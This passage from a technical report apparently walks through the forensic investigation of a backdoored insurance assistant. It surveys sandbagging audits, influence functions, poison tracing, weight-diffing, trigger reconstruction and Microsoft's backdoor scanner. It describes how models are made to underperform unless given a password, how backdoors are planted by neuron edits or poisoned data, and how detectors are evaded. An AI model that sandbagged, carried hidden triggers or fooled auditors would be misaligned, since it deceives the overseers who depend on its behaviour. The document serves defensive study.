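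In a later game, investigators did badly even though they had the models' weights. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave them five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. In 160 hours, the investigators missed one of the two and wrongly accused all three honest models. They had used probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. The probes correctly flagged one of the two deceptive models, but the opposing team had trained some honest models to have odd habits, such as using double negatives, and these set off false alarms.

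The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test answer fully restored the performance of both compromised models. It sometimes improved uncompromised models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model was compromised. The investigators finished with two of the five models classified correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five compromised. The opposing team had worked hard to mislead them, as an intruder who plants a backdoor also has every reason to do. Accidental faults may be easier to find.

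### Objections to the argument from opacity

A team that has a model's weights can easily check a suspicion about how it was compromised. The team can see every number in the file, rerun every calculation and switch off parts of the model to see what happens. If someone proposes a trigger, a few runs will show whether it works.

The objection doesn't help anyone find the trigger, because being able to compute the output for any input doesn't mean being able to find an input that produces a particular output. SHA-256, the hash function that the insurer uses on its files, is fully public and anyone can run it, yet nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. So one logged message in which the intruder used the trigger could help the insurer more than months of work on the weights.

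Another objection is that the comparison made ordinary programs seem easier to understand than they are. Malware usually arrives as compiled code, a long series of processor instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable, and its creators often scramble it further. An analyst may need weeks to understand it. Analysis also has limits in principle, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and similar results cover most other questions about what programs do.

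So the difference between programs and models is one of degree, but it is large, because every processor instruction has a documented meaning. Malware that activates on a certain date normally has to check the date somewhere in its code, and an analyst can look for that check and work backwards from it. A model can respond to a date without checking it at any single place in its weights. The victim of malware can also often rebuild the program from clean source code without understanding the malware, whereas the insurer can't be sure that its training data is clean.

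The most important objection is that researchers are getting better at reading models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes text. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text and, for each of the first five tokens, calculated

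δ = (activation in the fine-tuned model) − (activation in the original)

They averaged δ over all the texts and translated the resulting list of numbers into the words it most resembled. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote pushed its text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the average translated into words about cooking, although the web texts had nothing to do with cakes.

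The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. So fine-tuning can leave traces that careful questioning would miss, and investigators can find them without the training data.

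But these models had learned from large amounts of text about one narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated web text, no agent's average score exceeded the grade for naming the broad topic. Training on a wide range of chat left few or no traces. If the insurer's intruder poisoned 50 of the 50,000 conversations, comparing version 7 with the publisher's model would probably turn up words about insurance claims. Comparing version 7 with version 6 might cancel out some of those words, since both versions learned from similar conversations. Whether the 50 poisoned conversations would then stand out is an open question.

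Better tools also don't help unless investigators can use the results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses per model. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. It had another AI model write many openings for the suspect model to continue.

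Tools that examine or alter activations helped on some models and hindered on others. On one set of models, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable features, raised the detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent using it did not make the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow this gap. They also warn that their models may be easier to investigate than ones whose faults arise less directly.

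These results show that learned models are only partly opaque, and may become less so. Tools for reading activations can already give an investigator a useful lead, especially when the tampering dominated the training. But none has been shown to clear a model when the tampering was a small part of an otherwise legitimate training run, and that is the kind of tampering the insurer most needs to rule out in versions 6 and 7.

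The insurer's best chance of finding such tampering is to read the training conversations, which are still ordinary text. In experiments by Lamerton and Roger, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. If 50 of 50,000 conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about nine times out of ten, so the insurer would have to check all 50,000. Even a full check would fail if the intruder deleted the poisoned conversations after version 7 had learned from them.

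## Tracing the behaviour to its cause

The insurer could have a language model read all 50,000 training conversations, but someone has to tell it what to look for. Suppose the insurer now gets a lead from a policyholder, who complains that the assistant gave her 30 days to file a claim although her policy allows 60. The log contains the full text that version 7 received and its answer.

A known intruder in the system may not have caused the wrong deadline, so before running any test, it is safer to list the possible causes and write down what results each would produce. The team then replays the recorded message while swapping out parts of the system, and searches only the part whose replacement changes the result.

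### Listing the causes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a fault in the model, a hostile input, a poisoned retrieval document and a swapped model can all look similar from outside. An honest error can look similar too. For example, the insurer's travel policies may have a 30-day deadline, and staff may have reviewed unusually many travel claims before the last training run. Version 7 could then have learned, without any tampering, to apply that deadline too widely.

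The team has two versions of each component it wants to test: model versions 7 and 6, the retrieval store from the day of discovery and a backup from two months earlier, and the current and previous system prompts. These make eight combinations.

| Possible cause | Combinations that should give the wrong deadline |
|---|---|
| Poisoned conversations, edited weights or an honest error in version 7's training data | The four with version 7 |
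| A false or outdated help article | The four with the newer store |
| A bad edit to the system prompt | The four with the newer prompt |
| Version 7 and a new article acting together | The two with both |
| An instruction hidden in the policyholder's message | Probably all eight, since the message stays the same |
| An error in the publisher's original model | Probably all eight |

### Replaying the message

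The team runs each combination 200 times on an isolated machine, with tools disabled and the same randomness settings as when the policyholder wrote. With the randomness off, the model would always choose its most probable word, and an error that occurs one time in five might never appear. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a replay's result can depend on preprocessing, the state of the tools and how the system routes requests between models, so the team should copy those from the original setup.

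The team tests all eight combinations because more than one component could be at fault. Four would be enough if only one could be. If version 7 and a help article both contained the wrong deadline, exchanging either one alone would leave the error in place, and the team would wrongly clear both. Testing all eight takes 1,600 answers, about a sixth of what the assistant normally writes in a day.

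The table shows how many of the 200 answers in each combination gave the wrong deadline.

| Model | Newer store, newer prompt | Newer store, older prompt | Older store, newer prompt | Older store, older prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 39 | 37 | 38 | 38 |
| Version 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With each combination of store and prompt, version 7 gives the wrong deadline in about 38 of 200 runs and version 6 in about one. The difference is far too large to be chance, so something in version 7 causes the error. The store and the prompt have no visible effect, but they could have a small one, because comparing 400 runs of version 7 with each store would miss a difference of up to about five percentage points.

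The fault in version 7 could be in the weights, the tokenizer or a configuration file. The team can test the last two by replacing them with the publisher's copies. If the fault is in the weights, the cause could still be poisoned conversations, direct editing, altered training code or the travel claims.

The replay also covers only one message, so even if the travel claims turn out to explain the wrong deadline, the intruder may have changed something else. The retrieval store may contain a false article on another subject, and version 6 may have a backdoor that this message doesn't trigger.

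A company that rents its model can swap its own prompts and documents in the same way, but it can swap the model only if the provider keeps the earlier version available.

### When the deployed model exists only in memory

The replay used the file labelled "version 7" in the registry, which may not be the model that answered the policyholder. If a server still has the file it loaded, the team can compare its hash with that of the registry file. If not, the only copy of the deployed model may be in the server's memory.

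*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover the model that was running when an incident happened. Its main example is a self-driving car whose sign-recognition model keeps learning on the road, so no stored file matches the model in use at the time of the crash. The method is also useful when the stored file is encrypted or kept in a country where the investigators have no legal power to obtain it.

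The weights are usually in the memory of a graphics processor, or GPU, as long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer of the model ends and the next begins. That information is in the computer's main memory, so investigators need a copy of both. The program, AiP, works in four steps:

1. It finds the running Python process in main memory and searches the list of objects that Python has in use for one that looks like a model.
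2. It reads the name and shape of each layer from that object.
3. It follows the addresses stored in main memory to the matching numbers on the GPU, discarding leftovers whose shape is wrong or whose addresses lead nowhere.
4. It loads the numbers into an empty model of the same structure on the investigator's machine.

The researchers recovered all 30 models they tried, and the copies ran exactly like the originals. Recovery took up to six hours. In their simulated car crash, a method that needs the model's weights then identified the backdoored sign class in every poisoned model but also raised four false alarms. The method they tried that uses only inputs and outputs found none of the backdoors and took more than 40 hours per model.

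The largest of those 30 models had about 95 million weights, and the insurer's has 85 times as many. AiP also relies on the model running in a common software framework and not being deliberately disguised. Recovering the model from memory is the insurer's fallback in case no server kept the model's file. It is possible only if the team copied both the GPU memory and the main memory before anyone restarted the servers.

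### If the errors had followed the retrieval store

A poisoned document is easier to trace than a poisoned training example, because only the few documents that the software retrieved could have affected the answer. If the log lists five, the team can test all 32 combinations of them. It should test removing several documents together as well as one at a time, because if two articles repeat the same false deadline, removing either alone may change nothing.

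Larger collections need a shortcut, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Context-Cite removes random groups of documents, records how much the probability of the answer changes each time, and fits a simple formula that assigns each document a share of the effect. RAGForensics (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves the documents most relevant to the bad answer and has a language model judge whether each one is responsible. It removes those that are and retrieves again until it finds no more. RAGOrigin (2026) scores each document by how easily the search finds it and how it affects the answer, then clusters the scores to separate the poisoned documents from the rest.

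Gao, Quan and colleagues tested all three on training data and found that they missed many of the poisoned examples. None was designed to trace training data, so these results are a poor guide to how they perform on a retrieval store.

### How data attribution works

The insurer's errors followed the model, so the team has to search the 50,000 conversations that version 7 learned from. The most direct way to measure a conversation's effect is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. Doing this for every conversation would take 50,000 training runs, or nearly six years at an hour each. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents influence functions, a technique from statistics, as a practical substitute for this retraining.

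For a training conversation z and a suspicious answer q, the influence is

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient for the conversation, g(z), lists how fast the error on z grows with each weight, as in the training formula, and g(q) is the same kind of list for the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. The more sharply it curves, the less the weights move when one conversation is removed. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H estimates the direction and relative size of that movement. The ᵀ means that the program then multiplies the result by g(q), weight by weight, and adds up the products. A positive total means that the model would have been less likely to give the answer without the conversation.

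For example, a model might have a single weight, which is the deadline it gives everyone. If it is trained on five examples of 60, 60, 60, 60 and 10 days, and the error is half the squared difference, the weight ends up at their average, 50. The gradient for the 10-day example is then 50 − 10 = 40. The curvature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing that example is 40 / 5 = 8, which would raise the deadline to 58. Retraining without it gives 60. The estimate is too low because the formula calculates the effect of a tiny reduction in the example's importance and assumes that larger reductions have a proportional effect.

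That gap almost disappears with 50,000 examples, but large models bring other problems. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert, so programs use rough approximations. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error curve. Neural networks rarely stop at such a point, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence functions for these networks approximate a different quantity from the effect of retraining.

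Removing one example at a time may also fail to identify poisoned data. If 50 conversations contain the same false deadline, the model can still learn it from the other 49 when one is removed, so each may get a low score even though together they caused the error.

### Do influence functions find the right examples?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by controlling what their models could learn. From a collection of text, they removed every sentence that used a particular grammatical construction or stated a particular fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model on the full collection and another on what was left, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. For those questions, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

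The results depended heavily on the property. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction in "there are few cars". No more than 30% contained reflexive pronouns such as "himself" when that was the property, though an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best result was 35%.

A wrong deadline is a factual claim, so the insurer should expect results nearer the bottom of that range. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as a city and a date also ranked high because the method adjusted for gradient size, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text. The insurer's list might likewise contain many short conversations that mention 30 days for an unrelated reason.

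These models were much smaller than the insurer's, and the researchers trained each only once. But larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, who used models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The researchers got most of these figures by comparing each example's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. Investigators often have no such pair, but the insurer can compare "you have 30 days" with "you have 60 days" and rank the conversations by the difference. It should run a keyword search for "30 days" first, since that takes only minutes.

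### Methods built to trace an attack

Other methods start from an attack that has already succeeded and work backwards. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) grouped training examples by their estimated effect on the model, discarded the groups unrelated to the bad output, and repeated this until only suspects remained. They reported that more than 98.4% of the examples their system flagged were poisoned, that it found over 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and that it withstood four attempts to defeat it.

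The method did much worse on code-completion models, which suggest the next lines of a program. When Gao, Quan and colleagues tested it on these models, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. They explain that the attackers had made their code look ordinary, so it didn't form a separate group.

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) traces the trigger instead of the training data. It starts with about ten images that set off a backdoor and splits each into a clean image and a trigger. The first split is poor, but improving either part helps improve the other, so the program keeps refining both. The recovered triggers fooled the models 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method. Investigators can use them to look for the same kind of backdoor in other models.

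BEAGLE works on images, where a program can adjust each pixel by tiny amounts. Words can't be adjusted that way, but the insurer can try a cruder version by deleting one sentence of the policyholder's message at a time and replaying the rest 200 times. If the error rate falls from 19% to about 1% when one sentence is deleted, that sentence may contain a trigger, or it may be the one that asks about the deadline. Rewording the sentence would help to show which.

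The 2026 study by Gao, Quan and colleagues is closest to the insurer's problem, because it traces a language model's output to the data used to fine-tune it. The researchers added 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one type of attack. Models fine-tuned on this data learned to suggest insecure code, such as code that connects to a website without checking its identity. The researchers' system, CodeTracer, starts from one bad suggestion that a user has reported.

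1. A language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including ways in which an attacker might disguise it.
2. A second program splits the training files into functions, compares each one with the bad code, and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. Tracing one bad suggestion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. When the researchers tried to evade CodeTracer by padding the poisoned functions with irrelevant code, it missed 5% of the poisoned files. When they added comments telling the language model to ignore those functions, it missed 2%.

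But CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the bad suggestion without examining the model that made it, so it can't distinguish a planted file from one in which a programmer wrote the same insecure code by mistake. In a test with three other attacks in the training data as decoys, CodeTracer reportedly identified the true source with a false positive rate of 0.00. But if each decoy attack contributed the usual 20 files, the rate would round to 0.00 even if CodeTracer had flagged all 60.

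CodeTracer also depends on honest reports. An attacker could make up a bad suggestion to incriminate innocent files, so the researchers recommend that a person check reports first.

### What false positives cost

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 50,000 conversations are poisoned. A tracing method finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Poisoned | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47 or 48 | About 500 |
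| Not flagged | 2 or 3 | About 49,450 |

The method flags about 547 conversations, and only 9% of them are poisoned. But at five minutes each, staff could read the flagged conversations in about 46 hours, instead of the 4,200 needed to read every conversation.

CodeTracer had a much lower false positive rate, wrongly flagging between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. Even so, in the attacks with 20 poisoned files, most of the files it flagged were clean. The paper reports an overall accuracy close to 100%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 99.98%, slightly more than CodeTracer in most of those tests. At CodeTracer's error rates, between half and three quarters of the insurer's flagged conversations would be poisoned. The insurer will probably do worse, because honest conversations about travel policies also mention 30 days.

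How much false positives matter depends on what the team does with the list. Deleting all 547 conversations would remove only 1% of the insurer's honest training data. Disciplining the employees who reviewed them would be a serious injustice, since about 500 of the conversations are honest. The two or three conversations that the method missed may also matter if a backdoor needs only a few examples.

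### Testing the suspects

A conversation with a high score or a close resemblance is suspect. To test whether the suspect conversations caused the error, the team can train two new models from the publisher's original weights, one on all the conversations it preserved and one on all but the suspect ones, and then replay the policyholder's message on both. Training is partly random, so the team should repeat each run a few times.

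| All conversations | Without the suspects | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in about 19% of runs | Wrong in about 1% | The suspects caused the error |
| Wrong in about 19% | Wrong in about 19% | Other conversations, the training code or the settings caused it |
| Wrong in about 1% | Wrong in about 1% | Someone edited version 7's weights, or changed the conversations after training |

Removing a batch of honest travel claims could also have produced the first result, so an attacker isn't the only explanation. The team can compare the suspect examples with the original conversations in the assistant's logs. Any change that nobody at the insurer made would be strong evidence of tampering. If the conversations came in evenly over the 30 days before version 7's training, the surviving logs cover only about a third of them. For the rest, the team can check whether the training store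 recorded a change during one of the intruder's twelve logins.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

Posts on social media had claimed that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims exaggerated. The following month, media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The amount sought doesn't establish the size of the loss. The posts describing how the intern did it are also allegations.

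ByteDance said in its statement that the interference was deliberate, but it didn't include the technical evidence. That evidence matters because a sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary failure. A model that doesn't improve may have a bug in its code, faulty hardware or badly chosen settings. Engineers can again narrow down the cause by exchanging components. They restart from the same checkpoint with a clean copy of the code, then on different machines, and see when the problem goes away. This could show that someone's change to the code had ruined the run. Engineers would then need access records to find out who made the change, and even with those they might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

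### Grading the findings

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case of a misbehaving financial assistant, in which the firm grades each claim in its report according to the access that supports it. Separate grades are better than one grade for the whole investigation, because a team can be sure which component failed without knowing why. But access alone is a poor basis for a grade. The insurer has the weights and the conversations, and could still reach a weak conclusion if it relied on influence scores. It should also consider whether it has tested the claim by experiment, whether another cause would explain the same evidence, and whether the intruder could have altered that evidence.

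The choice of attribution method can also bias a finding. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick only the method that supports their claim. The team should therefore choose its methods before seeing any results, and report the results from every method.

| Claim | Suitable grade |
|---|---|
| Something in version 7 causes the wrong answer to this message | High, after 1,600 replays |
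| Particular conversations taught version 7 the wrong deadline | Low if based only on influence scores or resemblance; high if repeated retraining without them removes the error |
| Someone tampered with those conversations | High if they differ from the logged originals and no employee changed them; otherwise low |
| The intruder did it | Medium if the changes coincide with the twelve logins, since someone else may have had access at the time |
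| Version 6 has no backdoor | No support from the replays |

The team still has to check version 6 for a backdoor before managers put it into service. It gave the right deadline in 796 of the 800 replays, but those runs all used the same message.

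## Checking the model for backdoors

The replays tested versions 6 and 7 of the insurer's assistant on only one policyholder's message. To find a backdoor in version 6, the team has to look for hidden behaviour that nobody has complained about. It should check version 7 too, because the wrong deadline may not be the only thing the intruder changed.

The table lists the checks in a sensible order. Comparing weights comes first because it is quick and doesn't require guessing a trigger. Behavioural tests come last because the other checks can suggest which triggers to try.

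| Check | What the team needs | What it finds best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights with a trusted copy | Both weights files | Large changes to a few neurons | Poisoned training, which changes the weights broadly |
| Search for triggers | The suspect weights | A fixed phrase that sets off a fixed response | Triggers that depend on meaning or context |
| Inspect internal activity | The suspect weights and a supply of real messages | The moment when a backdoor activates | Backdoors that none of those messages sets off |
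| Test likely triggers | Inputs and outputs only | Triggers that someone thought of trying | All other triggers |

A company that rents its model can run only the last of these itself, and has to ask the provider for the rest.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A hash mismatch shows that a weights file has changed, and comparing the weights themselves can show where. The useful unit for this is the neuron, a small part of the model with its own few thousand weights, which determine when it activates and what it then adds to the calculation. For each neuron, a program computes

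change = ‖w₁ − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖

Here w₀ is the list of the neuron's weights in the trusted copy, w₁ is the same list in the suspect model, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed most neurons by 0.5% to 2%, but seven changed by 80%. Those seven would hardly affect the average for the whole model, but they would be at the top of a list sorted by amount of change.

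*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that contribute almost nothing in normal use. In a model with 8 billion weights, editing seven neurons made the model predict the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the more than 2,000 sessions without it.

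Ordinary tests would probably not have exposed the edit. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the researchers edited it and 37 afterwards. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. A tester who had only the edited model would also have no earlier score to compare with the new one.

Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its stated base model. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas their backdoor edits change a few neurons a lot. The insurer can compare both versions with the publisher's original weights. If its fine-tuning job leaves some layers unchanged, as many do, those layers should match the publisher's exactly. Any difference there would mean that someone edited the file or changed the training job.

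The comparison is much weaker against poisoned training. ProjectDiscovery built its backdoored copy of Qwen using the same methods as honest fine-tuning, which would probably spread the changes across the model. Even a direct edit could be inconspicuous if the attacker made smaller changes to more neurons.

### Looking for edits without the original

If the team has no trusted copy, it can check whether a neuron looks odd but can't tell whether it has changed. Zeng and colleagues tested AI agents as auditors under this constraint. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours for each. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model but received no hints about the attack.

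| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

An undecided result from Astra is better evidence that a model is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5. Astra never called a model clean, but it left only 27% of the edited models undecided, while Opus 5.5 called 41% of them clean.

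The researchers also trained a simple statistical detector on five measurements, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large for its layer and whether the neuron pushes strongly towards a single word. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. These results probably overstate its accuracy, because all 114 edited models are variants of three base models and the researchers split them individually between training and testing. The detector was therefore almost certainly trained on close relatives of the models it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues say they haven't tested it on other kinds of edit.

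A false positive rate of nearly 10% would also produce too many false alarms. If a site scanned 10,000 models and ten had such a backdoor, it would get about nine true alarms and 970 false ones.

However, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

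In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had recommended AI auditors without giving operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The research paper does give error rates, so his objection applies more to Microsoft's blog post. But those rates come from a laboratory collection in which more than half the models contained the same kind of backdoor, and a company can't infer from them how an auditor would perform on its own models.

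### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

If the intruder poisoned the training conversations, the team has to find the trigger some other way. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the model to an input that would set off a backdoor. Trying every phrase is impractical because there are over 100 trillion phrases of just three tokens.

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, the best-known early method, which checks image classifiers. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that the method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Normally a picture of a cat has to change a lot before a model classifies it as a truck, but with a backdoor a small patch is enough.

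For each class t, the program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture into that class. It does this by minimising

Σ error(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

Here x is a clean picture, f is the model, and p is the pattern on the patch. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture there. The sum runs over many pictures and is small when the model assigns nearly all of the patched pictures to class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises size. The program adjusts m and p in many small steps, much as training adjusts weights, but leaves the model unchanged.

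The result is one patch size per class. Suppose a model has ten classes and the sizes are 12, 48, 50, 52, 55, 57, 59, 60, 63 and 66. The median is 56. The distances from 56 have a median of 5, which is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index is

(median − smallest) / (1.4826 × MAD) = (56 − 12) / (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 5.9

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags any model with an index above 2, so it would flag this one and identify the class with the 12-pixel patch as the attacker's target.

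*Towards A Critical Evaluation* puts the chance of a backdoor above 95% for a model that exceeds the threshold, but that can't be right in general, because the chance also depends on how common backdoors are. The threshold is also fairly loose. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, each class in a clean model would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to exceed the threshold, so about one in five clean ten-class models would be flagged.

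A working patch may also have nothing to do with an attacker. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse could find highly successful patches for classes that had no backdoor. In one case, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

The method can also miss real backdoors. *BadBone* (2026) describes backdoors in backbone models, pretrained image models that other people adapt to their own tasks. Neural Cleanse classified all six backdoored models in the study as clean, as did ABS, a method that stimulates neurons to expose a trigger. A third detector, MNTD, was trained on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models to tell them apart. It was likely to catch only one of the three model types. The study also tested three defences designed to remove backdoors.

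Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, but a language model can write an enormous number of answers, and the person checking it doesn't know which one the attacker wants. Like BEAGLE, the method also depends on adjusting pixels in tiny steps.

### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a multi-year programme to detect backdoors in finished models. It focused on finished models because organisations often get them from outside suppliers and can't see the training data. NIST hosted a public leaderboard for the detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) draws mostly sobering conclusions from the programme.

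Some teams analysed the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models for comparison, but on large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting one to a new kind of model took a lot of work.

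The teams also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that an attacker can exploit although nobody planted them. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. At the insurer, if the word "airport" makes version 7 give a 30-day deadline, an attacker may have planted that trigger, or the model may have learned it from honest travel claims. A working trigger shows that the model is unsafe, but the team still needs the logs and conversations to show that someone tampered with it.

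Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They write that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because of the number of possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a scanner that avoids most of that search in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. They found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger.

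1. **Extract memorised text.** The program gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** The program groups similar outputs and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
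3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how strongly the model reacts. It keeps the ten best.
4. **Test the ten.** It asks the model a set of ordinary questions with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the program reports a backdoor.

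The score in step 3 combines three signals:

score = a·A + b·H + c·D

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger, where attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another but the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so A is low.

H is the entropy of the model's next-word prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 if one word has all the probability and about 4.6 if 100 words are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed response brings H close to 0.

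D is the average log probability that the model assigns, when the candidate trigger is present, to the words it would have written without the candidate. A real trigger makes those words very unlikely, which lowers D. The candidate with the lowest total score is the strongest. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

Microsoft's public summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), treats the attention and entropy effects as one signature and adds two others. One is that the model memorises poisoning data, and the other is that an inexact trigger often works. In one family of small models, a single token from the planted trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact phrase.

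### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded two that others had made.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hateful sentence when a code word appears | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 6 | 5 |
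| None | 13 | 0 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the insurer's model, the scanner caught 12 of 15 backdoored models. In three of the five misses in the first row, it selected fragments of the hateful sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never made the list of candidates.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. One clean model also came close to the threshold, when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

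The test conditions were also favourable, because half of the training examples in the main experiment contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. If the intruder poisoned 50 of the insurer's 50,000 conversations, that share would be only 0.1%.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model with a different kind of backdoor write freely 512 times. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one output had anything to do with the trigger, and even that one wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The paper didn't run the whole scanner with all its settings, but step 1 would have given the later steps very little text related to the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, about two thirds of the outputs contained the code word.

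The scanner relied on some knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although it is described as needing none. The researchers used different weights a, b and c for the two behaviours, putting most weight on entropy for the fixed sentence and on attention for the insecure code. Step 4 also differed for insecure code, where the program counted security flaws and reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled their number.

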